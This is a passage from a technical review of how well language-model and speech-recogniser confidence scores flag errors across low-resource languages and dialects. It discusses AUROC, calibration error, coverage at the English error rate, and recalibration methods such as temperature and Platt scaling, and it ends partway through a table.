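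Tests on whole languages have the opposite problem. A model that can barely answer questions in Amharic may have low confidence in nearly all its answers, but it can usually interpret much of a dialect of a language it handles well. Gemma's results on many dialects may therefore resemble its results on Ukrainian, where it had moderate accuracy and high confidence, but Huang and colleagues did not test any dialects.

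A team can compare signals by running each one on the same requests in the standard variety and in the dialect, then computing each signal's AUROC in the dialect. The signal with the highest AUROC best separates errors from correct answers there, and it may differ from the best signal in the standard variety.

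## Test results for languages with little training data

Researchers have tested confidence more thoroughly across languages than across dialects. In most of the language tests, confidence ranked answers less well in languages that are rare in training data. Grimbly compared English with 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof, and found a large gap in how well confidence ranked answers, but the cause is hard to determine.

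His main test set was AfriMMLU, which has 500 four-option exam questions in five subjects. Professional translators translated the questions from English into each language. He also used AfriXNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and three other benchmarks as checks. He tested models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The three confidence signals he tested were token probability, stated confidence and agreement among ten answers. Three models adapted to African languages did no better than guessing even in English, so he left them out, leaving ten models.

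The table shows five of the seven models in his main analysis and the average of all seven, with token probability as the confidence signal. Each cell gives the English figure, then the average for the African languages.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55% → 31% | 0.41 → 0.60 | 0.73 → 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 33% | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.79 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% → 33% | 0.24 → 0.47 | 0.77 → 0.58 |
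| Gemma-2-9B | 69% → 38% | 0.25 → 0.41 | 0.84 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% → 39% | 0.15 → 0.48 | 0.90 → 0.63 |
| Average of seven | 69% → 35% | 0.24 → 0.43 | 0.82 → 0.60 |

If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence would have been about 0.93 in English and 0.78 in the African languages, a drop of about 15 points, while accuracy dropped by 34. Larger models did not narrow the gap in AUROC between English and the African languages. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, and between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

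### Why hard questions lower AUROC

When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages, the gap in AUROC stayed at about 0.22. The smaller share of correct answers in the African languages therefore did not itself cause the gap, but AUROC also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 95 right, and answers 100 hard questions with a confidence of 0.40 and gets 40 right. Its AUROC over all 200 questions is 0.81, close to the English average in the table. That score comes entirely from separating easy questions from hard ones. Within each group, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. If every question in Yoruba were hard for this model, its AUROC there would also be 0.5, even though it assigned confidence in the same way.

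The gap of 0.22 may therefore arise because confidence is a weaker signal in the African languages, or because the model finds the questions harder in those languages. In any language, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly when questions are hard. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was only 0.54, lower than the average for the African languages over all questions.

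### Three adjustments for difficulty

To adjust for difficulty, Grimbly scored each English question in two ways, first by its error rate among 5,226 models from a public leaderboard and second by the errors of the other models in his own study. The table gives African AUROC minus English AUROC on AfriMMLU for the seven models, with 95% intervals. A negative number means that confidence ranks answers better in English.

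| English questions used | Difference, leaderboard score | Difference, other models' score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | −0.216 (−0.233 to −0.198) | −0.216 (−0.233 to −0.198) |
| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.015 (−0.039 to +0.056) | +0.024 (0.000 to +0.056) |
| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.046 (−0.101 to −0.001) | −0.062 (−0.091 to −0.029) |
| All, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 (−0.048 to +0.057) | −0.048 (−0.079 to −0.003) |
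| All, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.191 (−0.209 to −0.172) | −0.157 (−0.173 to −0.137) |

For the first adjustment, he started with the hardest English question and added easier ones until English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages, and the gap disappeared. However, this compares all the African questions with the English questions that models are worst at, many of which they answer confidently and wrongly. On that selection, even calibration was better in the African languages. Their ECE was 0.09 lower than in English, although it was 0.19 higher when all questions were included. When he used the same hard questions in both languages, a small gap in favour of English returned.

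Reweighting keeps every English question but gives the harder ones more weight until the weighted accuracy matches. This removed the gap under the leaderboard score and left a small one under the other score. The accuracies were far enough apart to make matching difficult. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the weights became so uneven that the effective size of the English sample was only 7% to 8% of its actual size. Under the leaderboard score, the calculation found no suitable weighting in about a third of the bootstrap samples.

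To compare the two languages at equal English difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups of similar difficulty, computed AUROC within each group for both languages, and averaged the results. This limits how much confidence scores can raise AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the difficulty score and on how he weighted the groups. The remaining gap was much less sensitive to individual questions than the slight African advantage on the hardest questions. In a check with all ten models, he had to remove 175 of 479 questions to bring the gap to zero, while removing 27 was enough to erase the African advantage.

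A question that is easy in English can be hard for the same model in Hausa. In the four easiest groups of questions, accuracy in the African languages was 46 to 56 percentage points below accuracy in English, while in the hardest group it was one point below. Across models and groups, the difference in AUROC correlated strongly with the difference in accuracy (0.86), and it was near zero where the accuracies were equal. Both accuracies were close to guessing there, however, so confidence could hardly separate correct answers from wrong ones.

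None of the three adjustments can therefore separate the explanations. Comparing the two languages at equal accuracy requires using different questions, because accuracy on the same questions differs widely. Separating the explanations would require questions that a model answers equally well in both languages and clearly better than by guessing, but AfriMMLU has very few such questions for these models.

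The results on AfriXNLI were similar but more extreme. The raw gap was −0.206. Matching accuracy with the hardest English questions reversed it to +0.097, but most or all of the gap remained at equal English difficulty. Even the largest models could only guess on the Lingala version, which suggests faulty items, but leaving Lingala out barely changed the raw gap.

### What depends on the explanation

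The right fix for the gap depends on its cause. If confidence is a weaker signal in Hausa, a better signal could let the rule catch more errors with the same model. If the questions are simply harder for the model in Hausa, a new signal will help little, and the developer should improve the model's Hausa or translate the questions into a language it handles better.

Grimbly tried the last option by translating the African-language questions into English with a small translation model. Across the eight models below 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose by nine points and AUROC by 0.06. For questions of equal difficulty in English, the gap narrowed from 0.18 to 0.14. Reading the question in an African language therefore seems to account for at least a quarter of that gap, since the translations would have contained mistakes. The raw gap was also only about half as large on elementary mathematics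 questions, where most answer options are numbers.

The cause of the gap matters much less to someone who receives a wrong answer that nobody reviewed. Confidence would have ranked equally hard English questions just as badly, but that does not protect a Hausa speaker. An operator judging whether a rule protects Hausa speakers should use the unadjusted results on the requests those speakers send. Grimbly recommends publishing the raw and adjusted gaps together, because the accuracy-matched comparison alone could hide the problem.

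### Coverage at the English error rate

Grimbly's measure of the practical cost is coverage-to-match-risk. It is the largest share of questions in a language that a model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while keeping its error rate at or below its error rate on all the English questions:

C2MR = max {*c* : r(*c*) ≤ r_English}

Here *c* is coverage and r(*c*) is the residual error rate at that coverage. A value of 1 means the model can answer every question in the language as safely as it answers English ones. A value of 0.4 means it has to escalate 60% of the questions to be that safe.

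On AfriMMLU, average coverage was 7.6%, with a 95% interval of 5.1% to 10.4%. The models would get about 650 of 1,000 questions in African languages wrong. At 7.6% coverage, the rule would let 76 answers through, about 24 of them wrong, and send the other 924 to reviewers. It would escalate about 96% of the errors, but only because it would escalate nearly every question. An operator without enough reviewers to check 92% of the questions would have to accept a higher error rate in the African languages than in English.

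A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised coverage from 7.5% to 50.8%, which is accuracy on the African languages divided by accuracy on English. Lower accuracy therefore causes about half of the shortfall from 100%, and imperfect ranking causes the rest. Grimbly also recalibrated each model separately for each language. This reduced average ECE on the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage stayed at 7.5% because recalibration kept the answers in the same order.

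Swahili had the highest coverage, at about 20%, and most languages were below 10%. Coverage was more closely related to the models' accuracy in a language than to the language's usual classification by available data. When Grimbly used agreement among repeated answers as the confidence signal, the three models he tested had no coverage at the English error rate, because even the answers with the highest agreement were wrong too often.

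These figures are optimistic in one respect, because he chose each threshold using the same answers he then scored. The English error rate, about 31%, is also much higher than most applications would accept, and a stricter limit could only lower coverage further. But these small models are often close to guessing on exam questions in these languages, and a stronger model could do much better.

### Where a study of 122 languages agrees

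Hossen and colleagues summarise earlier studies by Ahuja and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, which found worse calibration outside English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eight model families and also measured ranking. It used human translations of exam questions in 15 languages and the Belebele reading test in 122. The table gives exam results for five of the families, first for English and then averaged over the other 14 languages.

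| Model family | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3 | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Aya | 0.21 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.82 → 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.65 → 0.56 |

AUROC was higher in English for all eight families. On Belebele, LLaMA3's AUROC tended to be higher in languages with more web text (rank correlation 0.66). Its AUROC on the exam questions was 0.61 in Swahili and 0.58 in Yoruba, close to the African average of 0.60 that Grimbly measured for Llama-3.1-8B.

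The two studies agree much less on calibration. LLaMA3's ECE was five times as high outside English in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was nearly the same in both groups in Grimbly's. Qwen3 shows the opposite pattern, with almost no gap in the first study and a large one in the second. The studies used different languages, model versions and prompts. Zhou and colleagues gave eight worked examples in the language of the question, while Grimbly used an English instruction without examples. The ranking gap appears in both studies despite these differences, so it is better established than the calibration gap. A model can also have a ranking gap with almost no calibration gap. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, had only a slightly higher ECE outside English than in English, but its AUROC was 0.09 lower.

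A poorly calibrated model can also be underconfident on average. LLaMA3's average confidence on the exam questions was 36%, and it got 43% right. If it had been underconfident on every answer, its ECE would have been about 7 points. Its ECE was 22, so it must have been overconfident on a substantial share of its answers. Aya was overconfident in both English and the other languages, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%.

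Zhou and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty, so the ranking gap they found has the same two possible explanations. One of their experiments helps distinguish them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its token probabilities normally come from the last one. They took the answer from the last layer but measured its probability in earlier layers. For most languages other than English, calibration was best a few layers before the end, perhaps because the last layers adapt the output to training data that is mostly English.

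Averaging the better-calibrated layers for each language reduced LLaMA3's average ECE from 0.22 to 0.06 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. The questions and answers had not changed, so difficulty can't explain this improvement. At least some of the weak ranking came from the confidence signal, and the model's layers contained better information about its errors than its final probabilities did. These averages include English, so they don't show how much of the gap to English the method closed. Aya's AUROC did not improve. The method also requires access to the model's layers and a set of examples with known answers in each language, which rules it out for many commercial services.

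### Smaller gaps in decision models

Recent decision models lose far less accuracy between languages than the models in Grimbly's study, but their thresholds still don't transfer between languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 of these models in 14 languages. For each model, they set the threshold that gave 95% accuracy on the accepted English answers, then applied it to the same items in the other languages. The table shows changes from English in percentage points, averaged over the 25 models.

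| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | −2.0 | −0.8 | 93.4% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

Across all 13 languages other than English, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. In Russian, which has plenty of training data, the residual error rate rose from 5% to 6.6%. In Tamil, it doubled to 10%, even though coverage fell from 85% to 80%.

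The capture rate probably changed much less. If English accuracy on these items was about 89%, close to the models' average over all items, the rule captured roughly 61% of the errors in English and 57% in Tamil. Most of the extra errors Tamil speakers receive would then come from the models being wrong more often. Ranking was also somewhat worse in Tamil, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.90 in English. To bring the residual error rate in Tamil back to 5%, the rule could handle only 60% of requests, compared with 85% in English. This is the same kind of loss as in Grimbly's study, but much smaller.

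How much accuracy the decision models lost in Tamil depended heavily on the underlying language model. The eight built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, and the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Two models from the same developer lost 15.0 and 3.0 points because the first was built on Qwen3.8 and the second on Gemma 4. A language's share of web text is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular model will handle it.

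The measured gap also depends on how the test data were translated. On Belebele, the accuracy gap in Tamil was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 with translations by a language model. Du and colleagues suggest that machine translations stay closer to the English, which makes them easier for the models. About a fifth of the non-English items in their main comparison were translated by a language model, so the gaps in the table are probably underestimates.

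In the voice-assistant test by Yao and colleagues, the main effect was unnecessary review. Among requests that a model answered correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed without review 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often at a threshold of 0.9, depending on the model. The use of translated requests didn't fully explain the gap. When speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests and people translated them into English, gpt-6-luna handled 41% of the originals and 75% of the translations without review. Its accuracy was 67% on the originals and 86% on the translations, so some of the extra review was appropriate.

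When gpt-6-luna instead had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its residual error rate at the same threshold reached 29% in Urdu, compared with at most 8.1% in any language on the voice-assistant requests. The same model and threshold can therefore cause unnecessary reviews in one task and missed errors in another. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) reports missed errors on this kind of sentence-judgment task even in languages with abundant data. Thresholds meant to allow 5% errors in English let through 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French.

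Some tests show little difference between languages. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) translated mathematical, logical and factual tasks into an under-represented language. GPT-5.4's calibration changed only slightly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's got somewhat worse on factual recall. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the decision model Jev made 6 errors among 819 Portuguese answers with confidence of at least 0.97, and 5 among 862 English ones. Portuguese has far more training data than Tamil or Hausa, and a threshold of 0.97 is unusually strict, so this result is weak evidence about rarer languages or lower thresholds.

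## Test results for dialects and regional languages

Only a few studies have tested model confidence on dialects or regional languages. In two of them, the decision model Jev was calibrated about as well on such text as on other text, or better, although researchers had predicted it would be worse. Other models in the same studies did worse than Jev. None of the studies reports capture rates for a dialect and its standard variety, but some published results are detailed enough to estimate them.

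### Regional languages of Indonesia

Before they opened the test data, Fadli and colleagues registered their predictions that both ECE and AURC would be higher in Indonesia's regional languages than in Indonesian. Their first test set, NusaX, has the same 400 sentences in Indonesian and ten regional languages, including Javanese, Balinese and Buginese. Jev had to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Two larger sets from NusaTranslation cover sentiment and emotion in seven regional languages.

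The table shows the figure for the regional languages minus the figure for Indonesian, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean Jev did worse in the regional languages.

| Test set | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NusaX, sentiment | −0.036 (−0.054 to −0.018) | −0.040 (−0.060 to −0.020) | +0.058 (0.035 to 0.066) |
| NusaTranslation, sentiment | −0.020 (−0.037 to −0.010) | −0.023 (−0.037 to −0.008) | +0.039 (0.030 to 0.047) |
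| NusaTranslation, emotion | +0.010 (−0.013 to 0.024) | +0.017 (−0.002 to 0.036) | +0.090 (0.076 to 0.105) |

The prediction about ECE failed on all three test sets, and on two of them calibration was clearly better in the regional languages. Judging by the published F1 scores, Jev was right on roughly 88% of the NusaX sentences in Indonesian and 77% in the regional languages. Its average confidence must then have fallen by about 15 points, compared with about 11 points for its accuracy. By contrast, the confidence of the decision models that Du and colleagues tested in 14 languages fell only about half as much as their accuracy.

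Chance could explain part of the ECE result, because NusaX has ten times as many regional sentences as Indonesian ones and small samples inflate ECE. But average confidence minus accuracy doesn't have this bias, and it moved in the same direction.

The result also seems to be specific to Jev. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model with similar accuracy, was overconfident on the same sentences. Its ECE was higher than Jev's in all 25 language versions the researchers compared.

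### Why AURC got worse when ECE did not

ECE can improve while a model makes more errors, as long as its confidence also falls. Additional errors raise AURC, however, even when confidence ranks the answers equally well. Fadli and colleagues conclude that Jev's confidence ranks answers less well in the regional languages. To test this, we need to know how much lower accuracy alone would have raised AURC.

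The next table gives estimates of this for NusaX, and of what would happen if reviewers checked the least confident 20% of answers in each language. The estimates assume that confidence, on a suitable scale, follows one bell curve for correct answers and another with the same spread for errors. They also assume an AUROC of 0.85, which roughly fits Jev's AURC of 0.066 on a smaller NusaX sample.

| | Indonesian | Regional, ranking equally good | Regional, ranking worse |
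| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 88% | 77% | 77% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| AURC | 0.032 | 0.074 | 0.091 |
| Capture rate | 65% | 56% | 49% |
| Residual error rate | 5% | 13% | 15% |
| Review yield | 39% | 64% | 57% |

If ranking were equally good, the drop in accuracy alone would raise AURC by 0.042, which is almost three quarters of the measured rise of 0.058 and within the confidence interval. A fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.80 would account for the rest. Ranking may be somewhat worse in the regional languages, but most of the rise in AURC probably comes from Jev making more errors.

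The same could be true of the emotion data, which has the largest rise in AURC. Jev's accuracy was 5 to 34 points higher on the Indonesian original than on the regional version, depending on the language, so the average gap over the seven languages must be at least nine points.

The estimates suggest that a confidence threshold removes more errors per escalated answer in the regional languages than in Indonesian, although Fadli and colleagues say it removes fewer. Even with the worse ranking, reviewers would find an error in 57% of the regional answers they checked, compared with 39% of the Indonesian ones, because the regional answers contain more errors. The capture rate is still lower in the regional languages because the same number of reviews must cover almost twice as many errors.

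This calculation gives every language the same share of reviews. A fixed threshold would instead send more of the regional answers to review, because Jev is less confident in them. If Jev is also well calibrated near the threshold, the answers that pass would be about as accurate as their confidence indicates. Speakers of regional languages would then mostly get extra delay under a fixed threshold and extra errors under a fixed review quota.

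The published calibration figures combine all the regional languages, so poor calibration in one of them could go unnoticed. This is most likely for Buginese, because Jev's accuracy on it was 37 points lower than on Indonesian. The test sentences are also translations, which Fadli and colleagues note may be closer to Indonesian than spontaneous writing is. They may therefore be easier for Jev than real messages.

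### Sending uncertain answers to a second model

The same study tested escalation directly, with a second model in place of a human reviewer. On the emotion data, Jev had an F1 score of 0.629. IndoBERT, a smaller model that the researchers trained on labelled sentences in each language, scored 0.647. When IndoBERT handled the 30% of cases where Jev's confidence was lowest, the combination scored 0.676.

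Using Jev's confidence to choose which 30% of answers to escalate raised its score by almost five points, while escalating a random 30% would probably have raised it by only about half a point. Jev's confidence therefore identifies answers that are worth a second opinion, even in a test set made up entirely of regional languages.

The researchers tested nine combinations of test set and second model, using separate validation data to choose what share of answers to escalate. Three combinations scored clearly higher than the better of their two models alone, one scored clearly lower, and the other five showed no clear difference. In the combination that scored lower, the share chosen on the validation data was only 5%, which was too low for the test set. These scores cover all the languages together, so a gain could come mainly from the languages that Jev handles well.

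### Indian English

Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev on 18 social-science tasks, one of which involved dialect. In that task, Jev read a sentence and chose from 23 options the feature of Indian English that the sentence contained. Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that ECE would be higher on this task than on similar ones, because Jev's developer had probably trained it on little dialect text.

Jev was better calibrated on the dialect task than it typically was on similar tasks. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks that involve labelling short texts. Its ECE on the dialect task was also the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison, and the next lowest was 0.181.

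The test had only 266 sentences. With so few answers spread over 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would probably have an ECE of around 0.06 or 0.07 by chance. The small sample therefore can't explain Jev's low ECE, and Jev may have been almost perfectly calibrated on this task. The 95% interval of 0.060 to 0.131 is almost entirely above the measured value, which can happen with a small sample.

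A low ECE alone would not show that confidence was useful. One small model had an ECE of 0.086 on the same task but got only 1.9% of the answers right. The table shows what an escalation rule with a threshold of 0.9 would have done for Jev on five of the tasks, calculated from the published results.

| Task | ECE | Accuracy | Coverage | Capture rate | Residual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
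| Features of Indian English | 0.063 | 71% | 29% | 92% | 8% |
| Type of implicit hate speech | 0.210 | 44% | 18% | 92% | 26% |
| Emotion | 0.281 | 49% | 45% | 74% | 30% |
| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 0.302 | 57% | 64% | 42% | 39% |
| Empathy in peer support | 0.538 | 37% | 78% | 23% | 62% |

On the dialect task, the rule would have escalated 189 of the 266 answers, including 71 of the 77 errors. Six errors would have passed without review, so the residual error rate is uncertain (roughly 3% to 15%). ECE was more than three times as high for implicit hate speech, but the capture rate was the same because so few answers reached a confidence of 0.9. The rule failed worst on empathy, where Jev was highly confident in most of its answers and got most of those wrong. For this model, the differences between tasks were much larger than any dialect effect this test can show.

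### Language models on the same Indian English task

The paper's main text emphasises Jev, but its detailed results show the predicted fault in the other models. All 19 language models that Ibrahim and Zaki compared with Jev had a higher ECE on the dialect task than their own median over 15 tasks. Their confidence was a number that they stated with the answer. Some examples:

| Model | Accuracy on the dialect task | ECE on the dialect task | Median ECE over 15 tasks |
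| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 71% | 0.063 | 0.157 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45% | 0.272 | 0.066 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46% | 0.425 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43% | 0.377 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23% | 0.712 | 0.271 |

Claude Opus 5 had the best median calibration of all the models, but its ECE was about four times as high on the dialect task. An operator who had checked its calibration only on other tasks would have had no warning of this.

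Dialect may not be the cause, however. One small model not trained for the task got 44% of the answers right but had an F1 score of 0.03. This suggests it gave nearly every sentence the same label, which is correct for about 44% of them. Many of the language models had low accuracy but a much higher F1 score, so they probably made a large share of their errors on that label. They may have applied it differently from how the researchers intended, which would make them confidently wrong even if they had no difficulty reading Indian English.

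The results for Jev and for the language models compare different tasks, with different numbers of options and levels of difficulty, rather than a dialect with its standard variety. Naming a dialect feature is also unlike the work that most systems do with dialect text. A model might recognise a missing article as typical of Indian English but misread a customer's complaint, or it might understand the complaint without knowing what linguists call the feature. Ibrahim and Zaki say that one test on one dialect can't certify fairness.

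### Identifying Arabic dialects

*Evaluating Calibration of Arabic Pre-trained Language Models on Dialectal Text* (Al-Laith and Kebdani, 2025) tested eight models that identify which country's dialect a text is in. Expected calibration error (ECE) varied considerably across the 14 dialects compared, and Palestinian and Sudanese Arabic were among those with the highest ECE.

The study used two datasets, and the first can't show overconfidence at all. It started with more than a million texts, mostly from social media, which the eight models labelled themselves. The researchers kept the 127,646 texts on which all eight models agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. Every model therefore has an accuracy of 100% by construction, and the formula for ECE reduces to

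ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × (1 − confₘ) = 1 − average confidence.

A model with a confidence of 1 on every text would have a perfect ECE of 0, even if all eight models had made the same mistake. The highest ECE on this dataset was 0.44, which means that the model's average confidence was 0.56. The two lowest were 0.07, for models with an average confidence of 0.93. A high ECE for Palestinian Arabic on these texts would mean that the models were less confident about them, so an escalation rule would send more of them to review and be less likely to miss errors.

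Low confidence could also be appropriate for texts that are valid in several dialects, which Keleg and Magdy found to be common. If a sentence is equally natural in Palestinian, Syrian and Jordanian Arabic, a model should divide its probability between them, but this study would count the resulting low confidence as a calibration error.

The second dataset, NADI-2023, is a better test because people assigned the labels. It has 1,100 texts for each of the 14 dialects, so differences in sample size can't explain differences between dialects. ECE ranged from 0.02 for the two best models to 0.45 for the worst. A high ECE here can mean either overconfidence or underconfidence, and the study doesn't report which.

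At least one model may have been trained on these texts. The researchers tested ADI-NADI-2023, the model with an ECE of 0.45, on the training and development parts of NADI-2023. If its developers trained it on the same texts, it probably identified most of them correctly, and its high ECE would again reflect low confidence. One of the two best models, a baseline for the 2024 edition of NADI, may also have been trained on the 2023 data. If so, its ECE of 0.02 is weak evidence of how well calibrated it would be on new texts.

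The 14 varieties did not include Modern Standard Arabic because most of the models had no label for it, so the study can't show whether dialects are worse off than the standard variety. As with Indian English, the study also tests whether models can identify a dialect, which is different from understanding a request written in it.

### Speech and African American English

No published study appears to have tested whether a speech recogniser's confidence is equally reliable across accents or dialects, and none appears to have tested confidence on texts written in African American English. This gap is serious because differences in accuracy are well documented. For example, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that the recogniser Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a word error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers in the United States and 2.8% for white speakers.

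Speech recognisers can give each word a confidence score, so a rule could send uncertain words or recordings to a human transcriber. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested the scores of nine recognisers on 90 English recordings, without separating speakers by accent. AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. With the threshold that gave the best F1 score on each transcript, the scores flagged 36% to 64% of the wrong words, depending on the recogniser. An operator would probably do worse, because choosing the best threshold for a transcript requires knowing where its errors are.

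These percentages also leave out words that the recogniser skipped. A skipped word has no confidence score, so no threshold on word scores can flag it. The study counted 7,489 skipped words, roughly a sixth of all errors, judging by the recognisers' average error rates. If a recogniser skips more words in one dialect, a rule based on word confidence would miss more of the errors there, even if the scores for the remaining words were equally reliable.

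For all nine recognisers, recordings with more errors had lower average confidence, so confidence might also fall for speakers whom a recogniser transcribes badly. It is unclear whether it would fall far enough to trigger escalation. Google's recogniser, for example, had an average confidence of 0.94 despite a word error rate of 24%. Kuhn and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that confidence becomes less reliable as recognition gets less accurate.

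Dialect features may also differ in how they affect confidence. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined two features in 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 speakers. One was shortened consonant clusters, as in "tes'" for "test", and the other was the missing verb in sentences like "She happy". Shortened clusters mainly caused the five speech recognisers to get that one word wrong, while a missing verb raised the utterance's error rate more than shortened clusters did. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, with no clear further increase from the combination.

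A low confidence score on the shortened word could be enough to flag the first kind of error. When the speaker leaves out a verb, there is no spoken word to score, so a useful warning would have to come from the words around it. Mojarad and Tang measured only errors, but they have already identified where the two features occur in their recordings, so the same recordings could be used to test this.

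*Confidence-based Ensembles of End-to-End Speech Recognition Models* (2023) used confidence to choose between several recognisers on recordings of African American speakers and of accents from the British Isles. This requires comparing confidence between models rather than finding the errors of one model. A confidence score based on the whole spread of probabilities did better than one based only on the probability of the chosen output, and tuning it for each dataset helped further.

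For written text, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that sending uncertain comments to people is unfair if it works well only for comments that don't mention a protected group. However, the paper groups comments by whom they mention, not by dialect. The disinformation test by Lucas and colleagues is more relevant because most of the errors that dialect conversion introduced had very high confidence. To show that an escalation rule protects dialect writers less, researchers would have to compare the share of these very-high-confidence errors with the share on the original standard texts.

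## Recalibrating confidence and improving the model

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores after training so that they match observed accuracy. It needs only a sample of answers marked right or wrong, and it doesn't change the answers. If a system is overconfident in a dialect, recalibration is the obvious first step. Reducing errors or improving how confidence scores rank answers usually requires other changes, such as a different confidence signal, more training or a change to the input.

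### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the raw scores by a number T, the temperature:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the temperature that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a labelled sample. The answer with the highest raw score stays the same, so accuracy can't change.

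When the raw scores of two possible answers differ by *d*, confidence is now 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/T)). Suppose that in both the standard variety and a dialect, *d* is 4 for half of a system's answers and 2 for the other half. The system's scores are accurate for the standard variety but too high for the dialect.

| | *d* = 4 | *d* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, standard variety | 98% | 88% |
| Accuracy, dialect | 88% | 73% |
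| Confidence without scaling | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Confidence with one temperature for both (T = 1.1) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Confidence with a temperature for the dialect alone (T = 2) | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The shared temperature comes from a sample of 900 standard answers and 100 dialect answers, so it mostly reflects the standard variety and hardly changes anything. With a threshold of 0.8, every dialect answer still passes without review. If the dialect has its own temperature, the less confident half of its answers goes to review. Out of 1,000 dialect answers, reviewers would see 500, including about 135 of the 195 errors. The capture rate rises from 0% to 69%, and nothing changes for the standard variety.

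Platt scaling adds a second number, *b*, that moves all the scores up or down:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*·*d* + *b*)))

With two possible answers, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with *a* = 1/T and *b* = 0. Allowing *b* to vary helps when no single temperature fits. If 90% of the dialect answers with *d* = 4 were right and 60% of those with *d* = 2, the first group would need a temperature of 1.8 and the second 4.9. Platt scaling fits both with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = −1.39. But estimating two numbers takes more labelled dialect answers than estimating one. In a very small sample, *a* could come out negative by chance, which would reverse the ranking.

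### Why the ranking within a variety stays the same

AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher confidence, so an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can't change it. For the same reason, such an adjustment can't improve the trade-off between coverage and error within a variety, as Rabanser and Papernot point out.

A shared threshold is different, because each variety's scores move by a different amount. In the example, a dialect answer needs *d* of at least 2.77 to reach a confidence of 0.8 after scaling, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.94 before scaling. Giving the dialect its own temperature therefore has the same effect as keeping the original scores and setting the threshold at 0.8 for the standard variety and 0.94 for the dialect.

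Scaling also changes how answers from different varieties rank against each other. Before scaling, a dialect answer with *d* = 4 ranks above a standard answer with *d* = 2, although both kinds are right 88% of the time. After scaling, they tie. If reviewers take the least confident answers from a single queue, they will then spend more of their time on the dialect. The new ranking can improve AUROC over both varieties together without changing it within either one.

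With more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.85 and its three alternatives have 0.05 each, while another answer has 0.80 and its only alternative has 0.20. A temperature of 2 changes the two answers' confidences to 0.58 and 0.67, so the second now ranks higher. The effect is usually small. When Zhou and colleagues applied one temperature to LLaMA3 in 15 languages, its AUROC stayed at 0.64.

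### What a few hundred labelled examples can repair

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues trained two older models, mBERT and XLM-R, on tasks in English, then tested them in other languages. The next table shows XLM-R's ECE on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Label smoothing, which lowers the correct label's target probability in training, used only English data.

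| Method | Labelled data in the other language | English | Average of 14 other languages | Worst language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | None | 0.073 | 0.133 | 0.191 |
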